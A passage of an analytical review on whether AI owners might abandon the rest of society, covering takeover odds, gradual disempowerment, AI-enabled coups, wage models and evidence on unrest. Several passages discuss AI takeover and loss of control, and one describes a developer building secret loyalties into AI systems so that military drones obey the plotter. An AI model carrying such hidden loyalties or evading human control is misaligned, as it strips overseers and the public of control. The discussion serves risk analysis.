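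Christiano's estimates leave room for elite withdrawal to happen without a loss of control. In an interview, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Several approaches together could do better. Three independent methods with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one worked, though the true figure would probably be lower because one misunderstanding about how AI learns could defeat all three. Even if the odds of a takeover were even, people would still be in charge in about half of the probable futures, and elite withdrawal is one of the things that could go wrong in them.

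The objection casts more doubt on whether the owners would survive than on whether they would leave. An elite could decide to leave while its machines seemed obedient, and discover only later that they were not. In that case, most people would be abandoned and suffer for it before the owners lost everything too.

### Harms that add up

Some writers describe catastrophes that lie between a machine takeover and a deliberate departure by the rich. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

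1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. Together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe.

He assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, that change is slow enough for people to respond with the help of AI tools, and that AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit. These assumptions exclude the usual takeover stories. He argues that the catastrophe is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail, but not that it is likely.

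The harms interact mainly because some weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong, and constant emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Bales also describes "elite inaction", where the people with the most power to fix a problem may barely notice it. For example, an accident that closes a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.

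Bales's elites are therefore insulated but have not withdrawn, and they do harm by failing to act. This scenario requires much less of AI than Carvalho's, since private hospitals and gated communities already exist. The historical evidence for it is weaker. Bales cites Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), which argues that elite insulation contributed to the fall of past societies. Diamond's best-known example is Easter Island, but later research has not supported the claim that its population collapsed.

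In the last part of his argument, Bales drops his assumptions and considers three outcomes: a few people, companies or states could gain extreme power, AI systems could end up making most of the important decisions, or AI systems could take over outright. He thinks a takeover would be easier if power were already concentrated, because AI systems working for the powerful would hold much of that power from the start. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which some historians think went further in the south because power there was concentrated and a single strike could capture most of it. This is a serious problem for withdrawing elites, because dismissing their human staff would remove the people most likely to notice a misbehaving system and switch it off.

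*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes more generally between decisive and accumulative risks. In a decisive risk, one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing power, causes the catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, which people usually call ethical or social problems, until together they pass a critical threshold.

Thresholds help explain how a series of private decisions could lead to a collapse. Suppose a hospital costs $50 million a year to run and receives $6 million a year from the workers of each of ten local employers. When one employer automates and dismisses its staff, the hospital's income falls from $60 million to $54 million and it stays open. When a second does the same, income falls to $48 million and the hospital closes, so workers at the other eight employers lose it too. Neither employer intended this,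 and neither decision alone would have closed the hospital.

Elite withdrawal could be one of the harms that accumulate, but Kasirzadeh's account doesn't depend on it. Disinformation, cyberattacks and failing infrastructure could push a society past the same threshold even if its rich people had stayed and suffered with everyone else.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that doesn't require AI to rebel. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI took over the work, people would lose most of their income and with it their influence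 as customers. Governments would also need them less, for the reasons Drago and Laine give, and AI could produce much of what people read and watch.

Trouble in one system would spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that let it replace more of them. Kulveit and colleagues think even a well-meant remedy can backfire. If the state taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend completely on a state that no longer needs them. This is a fair warning about every public fund and dividend that optimists propose, although relying on an unreliable state for income is still better than having none.

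Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. It is relative if people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while a shrinking share of the economy serves human purposes. It becomes absolute if people can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The main difference from withdrawal is that the owners lose control. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on human approval for every decision to lose to companies that let AI decide. The owners would then hold shares in businesses they couldn't follow or direct, and some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Every system could be doing what someone asked while the economy as a whole served nobody. Aligning individual systems, which is enough to prevent an ordinary takeover, would not prevent this.

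Elite withdrawal and loss of control of AI could look alike from outside, with rich companies, poor people and closed schools. A majority owner could test which had happened by ordering a company to spend half its output on feeding the unemployed. If the machines obeyed and the company survived, the owner had been in control all along, and the poverty had been a choice. If the order bankrupted the company within months, or if nobody could find out whether the machines had carried it out, the owner had lost control too.

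This makes competition central to the argument, as it is for Drago and Laine. Firms and armies with dangerous rivals might have to hand decisions to AI because it is faster, but a few secure owners could take the time to check what their machines were doing, and might stay in control.

Researchers disagree about where the boundary lies between this scenario and loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents. In its example, companies adopt AI widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to survive. This is close to the abandonment scenario, but without the elite. The paper suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. These remedies would help in either case, so they matter more than the classification.

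*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because a severe enough breakdown might interrupt that progress. Chip factories need stable power, specialised suppliers and skilled staff, and a society that could no longer pay for hospitals might struggle to provide them. People might then regain some influence because owners would need them again, but in a much poorer world.

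### Seizing power with AI

A small group could also use AI to take over a state. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The people most likely to attempt a coup are the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Established democracies would also be at risk.

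Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Davidson and his colleagues identify three ways AI could remove this check on their power. A president might replace human staff with AI loyal only to the president. An AI developer might build a secret loyalty into its systems, and the army might then buy drones that would one day obey the developer's chief executive. Or a few people might, for some months, have sole access to a hacking or planning system that nobody else could match.

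Secret loyalty complicates the comparison with loss of control. The drones would be perfectly aligned with the plotter, but the generals who thought they commanded them would see machines that had stopped obeying.

A coup is misuse by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard, because it might never happen if one plotter changed his mind. It also differs from withdrawal in its purpose. People who seize a state usually want to run it, which keeps them tied to the population, and they might feed everyone well to be admired. Owners who want to withdraw may not need a coup if the law already lets them keep their property and leave. But a coup could remove voters' power to tax whatever the owners leave behind, which is the obstacle that worries them most.

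The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate rests largely on gut feeling and assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. The risk is lower for routes that involve only the head of a company, about 8% in total, because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

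If that is roughly right, the elite most likely to end up dominant controls a state, unlike Carvalho's household, which only owns a factory. Rulers have less reason to withdraw than owners do, because a ruler who leaves gives up what he rules. But rulers could still neglect everyone else without leaving, as the president of Equatorial Guinea has done.

### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

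Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His examples, according to Bales, include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Extinction through loss of control of AI would qualify, but elite withdrawal is harder to classify because a few people would be flourishing.

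Suppose that 100,000 people lived well on protected estates while everyone else died. If their numbers then grew by 2% a year, the population would return to 8.3 billion after about 570 years, and it would still have today's science. If humanity's potential means what the species could one day achieve, most of it would have survived. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe is about the future that remains, not how many people die, so on that reading an event could kill more than 99.99% of people without being an existential catastrophe.

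The potential might be lost anyway. Bales argues that if a small group kept extreme power for a very long time, the world would be unlikely to reach the widespread flourishing that might otherwise have been possible. His argument applies most clearly if the excluded majority survived in permanent poverty, which would resemble Ord's dictatorship. It is less convincing if the majority died and the survivors' descendants shared things fairly among themselves.

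The answer therefore depends on whether the arrangement would last. Human elites quarrel, die and leave their property to heirs with other ideas, and excluded people who still had land could rebuild. Obedient machines might make the arrangement last longer, because they could keep enforcing a founder's instructions for centuries after the founder's death. Withdrawal in a single country would not qualify, however badly it went, if the rest of the world remained intact.

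Another difficulty is that a withdrawal spread over fifty years might not contain the "single decisive event" that Ord, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, says he has in mind. Kasirzadeh replies that slowly accumulating harms can destroy as much as a sudden blow. That seems right, since a dystopia that arrives gradually could still be permanent.

One of Drago and Laine's readers said that a world in which 1% of people were very rich and everyone else was dying of poverty would be better than one in which AI had killed everybody. The difference is enormous for anyone who ranks risks by humanity's long-term potential, because the first world would have 83 million survivors who could start again. Anyone who counts deaths would see much less difference, since about 8.2 billion people would die in the first world and 8.3 billion in the second.

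## Whether owners will stop needing human workers

Owners might keep hiring people even if their machines obeyed every order. A machine that can do every job better than any person still can't do every job at once, so its owner may gain by leaving some work to humans.

### Why people could keep their jobs

The economist Noah Smith gives an example of how a human could keep a job that AI does better in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. Suppose one unit of computing power can act as a doctor for an hour and provide $1,000 worth of care, while a human doctor provides $200 worth. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus the value of whatever engineering the doctor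 can manage, which is presumably not much.

Economists say that the human has a comparative advantage in medicine, because the work the human gives up to see the patient is worth less than the work the AI would give up. Even people who are worse than AI at everything have a comparative advantage in something. AI is already too expensive for some jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models.

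Smith argues that well-paid jobs for people are possible, not certain. His argument depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people, such as computing power. Energy and land don't qualify, because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners found better uses for the city land under the stables and for the time people spent looking after the animals. Demand from AI could similarly raise the price of energy until people couldn't afford food.

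Smith thinks this is avoidable. The cost of building a chip plant doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy seems to limit the supply of chips. Governments could also restrict the land and energy that data centres use, but how well that protects people depends on how much influence they have over their governments.

### When a job doesn't pay enough to live on

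Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but not how much the job pays. In Smith's example, the AI provides five times as much care per hour as the human doctor. If chips became so plentiful that the computing power it uses cost only $50 an hour, nobody would pay the doctor more than $10 an hour. If it cost $5, the doctor could earn at most $1, even with a comparative advantage in medicine.

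Smith replies that a richer society would continue to find more valuable uses for AI, which would keep its price from falling. That may happen, but the principle doesn't guarantee a living wage even now. A reader in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could fall that far, using a standard formula for an economy's output:

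$$Y = A L^a K^b, \qquad \text{wage} = a A L^{a-1} K^b$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. The wage is what one more worker would add to output. If AGI can do any job, each new copy of it counts as another worker.

Suppose $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.4 and the wage is $60,000. If AGI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about $24,000. A hundredfold increase lowers it to about $9,500. Barnett thinks something like this could happen quickly, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

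But AGI would also help to build factories and invent better technology. If capital grew tenfold along with labour, the wage would return to $60,000. The lasting problem is the fixed supply of land and some other resources. If these resources have an exponent of 0.1 and capital has an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital reduces the wage by about 21%. A 26% improvement in technology would make up for that, so wages could keep rising as long as technology kept improving.

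Barnett expects this to go on for many years but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a floor under wages, because when pay fell too low, people died and workers became scarcer. AGI would remove that floor, since machines could keep working for the cost of their electricity.

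He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. Even then, people could live on investments, welfare or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they would live well.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Barnett's formula starts after AGI has arrived. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also model the years before it. They divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another.

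While human workers are scarce, and with the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is:

$$Y = \frac{A}{\dfrac{\Phi^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}}$$

As the share of tasks that machines can do ($\Phi$) rises, the same number of workers crowd into fewer human-only tasks. When $\Phi/(1-\Phi)$ exceeds the ratio of capital to labor, $K/L$, there are too few of these tasks to occupy every worker. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

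Korinek and Suh start with machines doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker. If capital never grew, their formula would give the following results, with output and wages both starting at 100:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

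Wages reach their lowest point while people are still the only ones who can do 18% of tasks. But automation also makes investment more profitable, and new capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. If capital had doubled by the time machines could do 80% of tasks, the wage would be 119 instead of 44. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it:

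| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grow with output, at about 2% a year | Falls slightly |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation | Falls towards zero |
| AGI in 5 years | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Falls towards zero |
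| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Falls, then partly recovers |

If some tasks always remain, wages can survive surprisingly fast automation. By the paper's formulas, they keep growing in the long run as long as the human-only tasks shrink by less than 18% a year. At 12% a year, for example, output would eventually grow by 18% a year and wages by 12%, so workers would get richer while their share of income shrank towards zero. (The paper has the labour share rising to one in this range, which seems to be a slip, because its own formulas have wages growing more slowly than output.)

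This result is fragile, however. When Korinek and Suh add a resource such as land or minerals that earns 10% of income and can't grow, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and human labour stops being scarce after 25. That simulation leaves out improvements in technology, which could raise wages. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people. In the model, reserving enough jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

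### Restrepo's economy that wouldn't miss its workers

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines what happens to wages in the long run. He assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Food and energy production are probably bottlenecks, while live music and hospitality may be supplementary.

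In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If AI produced all the energy and people grew all the food, energy could expand a thousandfold while food stayed the same, and the shortage of food would limit the whole economy. AI would therefore have to grow food too. People could work alongside it, or do supplementary jobs that aren't worth the computing power.

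Nobody would pay a worker more than it would cost to have AI do the same work, so wages can't rise above that cost. Total output, however, grows with computing power. Workers' share of income therefore falls towards zero, because it can't exceed the share of the economy's computing done by human brains rather than chips.

By Restrepo's rough figures, the world's computers could perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second, and a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$. The figure for computers is a 2023 estimate and is probably too low by now. On these figures, all the world's computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8.3 billion people, they would have to become between 83,000 and 8.3 million times more powerful, which would take 16 to 23 years if their power doubled every year. At that point, the labour share could be at most half. All of this is very uncertain,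 because brains may be inefficient at some tasks, such as accounting, and efficient at others, such as walking across a building site.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because some of them could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If AGI also speeds up science, his equations imply that wages would keep rising with technology, even as labour's share of income approached zero.

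But the zone also needs the farmland, power stations and factories that today's wages depend on. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such things are scarce, because the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and land. He adds that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". However, the poorest half of the world owns almost nothing, so it would receive little of the income from these other factors.

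This may explain why Restrepo's workers gain while Korinek and Suh's lose almost two-thirds of their pay. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which labour is the only scarce input. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals what people would earn if machines did nothing, so by Restrepo's standard their workers haven't lost anything either. They lose only the part of their wages that machines had added, which is most of what they earn today.

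### What AI could do by late 2026

Both models assume that machines will eventually be able to do nearly everything. The Remote Labor Index measures part of the remaining gap by giving AI agents freelance projects that real clients had paid for and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name scored 41.3% about a year later, roughly twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been rapid, but the best agent still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

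Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because the client describes the work in advance and judges a finished product. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average score of 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

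That may soon change. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the best models then available. But the last few percentage points may matter most, since an employer can't publish a report that gets its main finding wrong.

AI can also do a lot of work without much more reaching customers. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. That is roughly the result we would expect if writing code were 36% of the work of releasing software. Doing that part 2.8 times as fast would cut 100 hours of work to 77, allowing 30% more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the other 64 hours would remain, and releases could rise by only 56%. Software companies will still need people until AI can do the rest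 of the work too.

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is over 60% among computing and publishing firms. Using AI also falls far short of running a business without staff.

There is less evidence about physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test that uses simulated robots, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. This suggests that software for controlling robots is improving fast. But simulated robots don't wear out and can't injure patients. Owners who wanted to live without nurses, plumbers and farm workers would need real machines that worked reliably for years, and other machines to repair them.

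### The argument from slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they argue that the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. A hospital with an excellent AI doctor, for example, would still have to decide who is liable for the AI's mistakes, connect it to old record systems, win over staff and satisfy regulators. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which is consistent with Epoch's results.

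This is a good argument against a sudden collapse in wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives capital time to catch up, which can determine whether wages rise or fall. Slower automation would also give people more years with votes and jobs to bargain with.

The slowness of existing organizations to adopt AI is a weaker argument about whether owners will eventually stop needing human workers than about when. Once AI can do a job well and cheaply, a new company can start without the staff and procedures that slow down an old one, and take its customers. A rich family also doesn't need a hospital board's permission to use robots in its own house, though it couldn't stop relying on human workers much sooner than its suppliers could automate.

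### Needing few workers and needing none

Past automation did most of its harm while owners still needed many workers and no company could have operated without any. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that automation accounts for 52% of the increase in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980. Automation tended to remove jobs that paid more than the workers could earn elsewhere, about 35% more on average. Unions can be one reason for such higher pay, so automation may have removed some of the jobs in which workers had the most bargaining power.

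Experts disagree about how far AI will go. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, note that some of those who expect AI to replace workers predict partial automation, while others foresee almost complete replacement. The difference might not show up in wages. Korinek and Suh's formula, with capital again held at its starting level, gives the following loss of output if workers left:

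| Workers who leave | Machines can do 61% of tasks | Machines can do 90% | Machines can do 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40% | 9% | 9% |
| Nine in ten | 86% | 35% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 18% |

In both of the last two columns, wages before anyone leaves are 36% of their starting level, and owners would lose very little if half the workforce left. But if everyone left, owners whose machines could do 90% of tasks would lose everything, while owners whose machines could do every task would lose less than a fifth.

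The withdrawal scenario requires conditions very close to those in the last column. Owners wouldn't have to automate everything, because they could take a few people with them. If each of today's 3,302 billionaires kept a staff of 1,000, they would employ about one person in 2,500. In the model, production with that few workers would fall by 99% if machines could do 90% of tasks, but by only about a quarter if machines could do 99.7%.

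Owners who only wanted to live comfortably might accept the larger loss, since 1% of today's world output would still give each billionaire over $300 million a year. But real industries can't shrink as smoothly as production does in the model. A chip plant with 1% of its engineers would probably make no chips. Owners might also still need customers, or human soldiers and police to protect their property.

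Wages could therefore fall below the cost of food years before owners could withdraw from society. During those years, most people would have lost their individual bargaining power, but workers doing the last tasks that required humans could still stop production if they acted together.

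## Whether inequality and automation cause unrest

Workers whose pay had fallen below the cost of food would have good reason to riot or rebel, though people often put up with terrible conditions for a long time. Researchers disagree about whether inequality makes unrest more likely, partly because they study different events. Some study riots, which a few hundred angry people can carry out in an afternoon, while others study civil wars, which require an armed group that can survive against an army for months or years.

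*Income Distribution, Political Instability and Investment* (1995), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti, is a standard source for the view that inequality contributes to unrest. Using data on 71 countries from 1960 to 1985, they found that more unequal countries scored higher on an index of political unrest, and that the resulting uncertainty reduced investment. If they are right, unrest could cost owners money without overthrowing them. But in the version published in 1996, the index counts coups along with assassinations and deaths in political violence, so a country with repeated coups would score highly even if the public never protested.

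Sudden losses may provoke more unrest than wide inequality that people are used to. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted events such as demonstrations, general strikes and assassinations in Europe between 1919 and 2008. When governments cut spending by 5% of GDP or more, there were about four of these events per country each year, over twice as many as when spending rose or fell only slightly. Tax rises made little difference. Governments tend to make deep cuts in bad times, so recessions may explain some of the unrest. Still, if AI deprived a state of most of its tax revenue, as Carvalho expects, it would have to cut spending by far more than 5% of GDP, which would probably cause unrest.

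### Why inequality predicts civil war so poorly

The two most influential statistical studies of civil war found no clear effect of income inequality. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) examined 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. It identified more than 120 civil wars, defined as conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people, with at least 100 deaths on each side. A country's Gini coefficient did not help predict where these wars began.

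Average income was a much better predictor. Over a decade, a country near the bottom of the world's income ranking had about an 18% chance of a new civil war, compared with about 11% for one in the middle and less than 1% for one near the top. Most of these wars involved small bands of guerrillas in the countryside, and even large conflicts rarely had more than 10,000 active fighters. Fearon and Laitin explain the link with income by arguing that almost every country has that many angry people, so the risk depends on whether the police and army are good enough to find them.

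Collier and Hoeffler reached a similar result in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, using 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. The average Gini coefficient was almost the same before a war (0.410) as in peaceful periods (0.406). They think rebellion depends mainly on opportunity, including money for weapons and recruits who have little to lose by joining. During the Russian civil war, for example, soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter, because most were peasants with a harvest to bring in. *Beyond greed and grievance* (Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner, 2009) extended the data to 2004 and again found little evidence that people's motives explained where wars broke out.

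These studies had too little good data to rule out an effect of inequality on civil war. Collier and Hoeffler could use only 41 of their wars to test income inequality. Their estimate implies that a country ten points more unequal on the 0-to-100 Gini scale has about 16% higher odds of civil war. But the margin of error runs from 18% lower odds to 65% higher, so a fairly large effect remains possible. Fearon and Laitin had inequality figures for only 108 countries and described the data as poor.

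### Inequality between groups

A Gini coefficient shows how unequal incomes are, but not who is poor. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people earn $10,000 and half earn $30,000, so both have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. In the first, every ethnic group contains the same mix of rich and poor. In the second, all the low earners belong to one ethnic group. They share a language, leaders and perhaps a homeland, and they can easily blame another group for their poverty. A rebellion would be much easier to organise in the second country.

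Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, tested this idea worldwide for the years 1991 to 2005. They laid maps of where ethnic groups live over estimates of local economic output, which gave them an income per person for each group, $g$, to compare with the national average, $G$:

$$\text{inequality} = \left[\ln\left(\frac{g}{G}\right)\right]^2$$

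This is zero for a group with average income, and the same for a group with twice the average as for one with half.

Cederman and his colleagues found that groups richer or poorer than the national average fought more often. In their main estimates, a group's odds of entering a new conflict were about 2.3 times as high if its income was half or double the national average, 3.2 times as high if it had no share in national government, and 7.4 times as high if both were true. The typical risk was only about 1% a year.

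These estimates depend on 42 outbreaks of conflict and income data from a single year, 1990. The method also works only for groups that live in separate areas, so it can't measure the gap between Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. But it helps explain why the earlier studies found so little, since inequality between groups can be large in a country where inequality between individuals is modest.

The result for rich groups is particularly relevant to elite withdrawal. Cederman and colleagues found that inequality between groups mattered for wars over territory, but not clearly for wars over control of the government. Slovenes and Croats, for instance, were richer than the average Yugoslav when they broke away in 1991. Collier and Hoeffler suggest that rich regions might rebel to avoid sharing their wealth. If most of the income from AI went to one region, and its people already thought of themselves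 as a separate nation, they might try to secede and take the tax base with them. The evidence is much less informative about conflict between owners and unemployed people who live in the same city and belong to the same ethnic group.

### Leaders who weaken democracy

Instead of taking up arms, angry people in a democracy can vote for a leader who promises to break the system. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 92 countries between 1995 and 2020 and identified 23 periods when elected leaders harassed journalists, weakened courts or interfered with elections.

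More unequal countries were more likely to be in a period of erosion. The predicted chance that erosion was under way in any given year was 4% for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the study. New periods began less often, in only about 1.2% of cases per year, but lasted nine years on average.

Rau and Stokes think inequality leaves many voters feeling that courts, parliaments and newspapers serve somebody else, so they care less when a leader attacks them. Inequality is also associated with deeper hostility between parties, which makes people more willing to excuse their own side. Both explanations are plausible, but a correlation across countries can't establish them. Corruption, for example, could both increase inequality and weaken democracy.

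Other researchers have found that inequality has little or no effect on democracy. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no effect on the quality of democracy, however they measured inequality or democratic quality. Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), in *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, also found no clear overall effect. *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, a blog post, criticises Rau and Stokes for using too few controls. It reports new tests that follow countries over time, in which most effects were tiny or indistinguishable from zero.

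Rau and Stokes ran a test of this kind and still found that inequality mattered. But such a test draws evidence only from countries whose status changed, and democracy eroded in just 22 of them. High inequality is therefore a reasonable warning sign for a democracy, but nobody has shown that it is a major cause of erosion.

If the link is real, it could both help and harm ordinary people. Some of these leaders redistribute money. Incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, and even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi have favoured more generous spending than rival right-wing parties. Voters might therefore receive more money from such a leader, but the same leader might make it harder for them to remove a successor who stopped the payments.

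### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Better evidence that automation can cause unrest comes from rural England. In winter, labourers there earned much of their living by beating grain from its stalks by hand. Threshing machines could finish months of this work in a few weeks. Between the summers of 1830 and 1832 there were 3,000 riots, the largest wave of unrest in England since 1700, according to figures quoted in *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Scaled to the population of the United States today, that would be more than 70,000 riots. Labourers burned farmhouses, sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing" and, above all, smashed threshing machines.

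Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, examined whether the machines had caused the riots. They used farm advertisements in old newspapers to locate machines and found more rioting in parishes that had them. This alone is weak evidence that the machines caused the riots, because farmers with rebellious workers may have been more eager to buy machines.

To get around this problem, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. The machines were useful mainly for wheat, which grows well in heavy soil, and a parish's rebelliousness could not affect its soil. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of heavy-soil parishes had machines and 25% had riots, while 10% of light-soil parishes had machines and 15% had riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then machines in 20 more parishes per 100 led to riots in 10 more, so having a machine would raise a parish's chance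 of a riot by 50 percentage points.

The method fails if heavy soil caused riots in some other way. Wheat areas might have had poorer labourers or longer winters without work even before the machines came. Caprettini and Voth's result is still much more convincing than a simple correlation, and the pattern of riots fits their explanation. There was less rioting where labourers could find other jobs, and the machines caused more rioting where enclosure (the conversion of common land into private property) had already made people poor.

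This suggests that the risk of unrest depends heavily on what displaced workers can fall back on. A labourer near a growing town could look for a job there, and one with grazing rights could keep a cow. If AI did nearly every job, displaced workers would find few jobs elsewhere, and those without savings or public support would be in a similar position to the labourers who rioted most.

But the labourers of 1830 also had advantages that people might lose. Farmers still needed them for the harvest, and their barns were easy to burn at night. According to an abstract of the working paper *Rage Against the Machines*, farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards. The owner of a guarded data centre a thousand miles away would be much harder to intimidate.

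### Robots, AI and the ballot box

In modern democracies, automation has so far changed votes more visibly than it has caused riots. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, because someone who had lost a factory job to a robot and now drove a van would seem unaffected if judged by their current job. People more exposed to robots by this measure were more likely to support the radical right.

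In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump gained more votes in 2016 in parts of the United States with more robots. They calculated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if the use of robots had not grown in the preceding years. But he won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so almost any small advantage could have been decisive.

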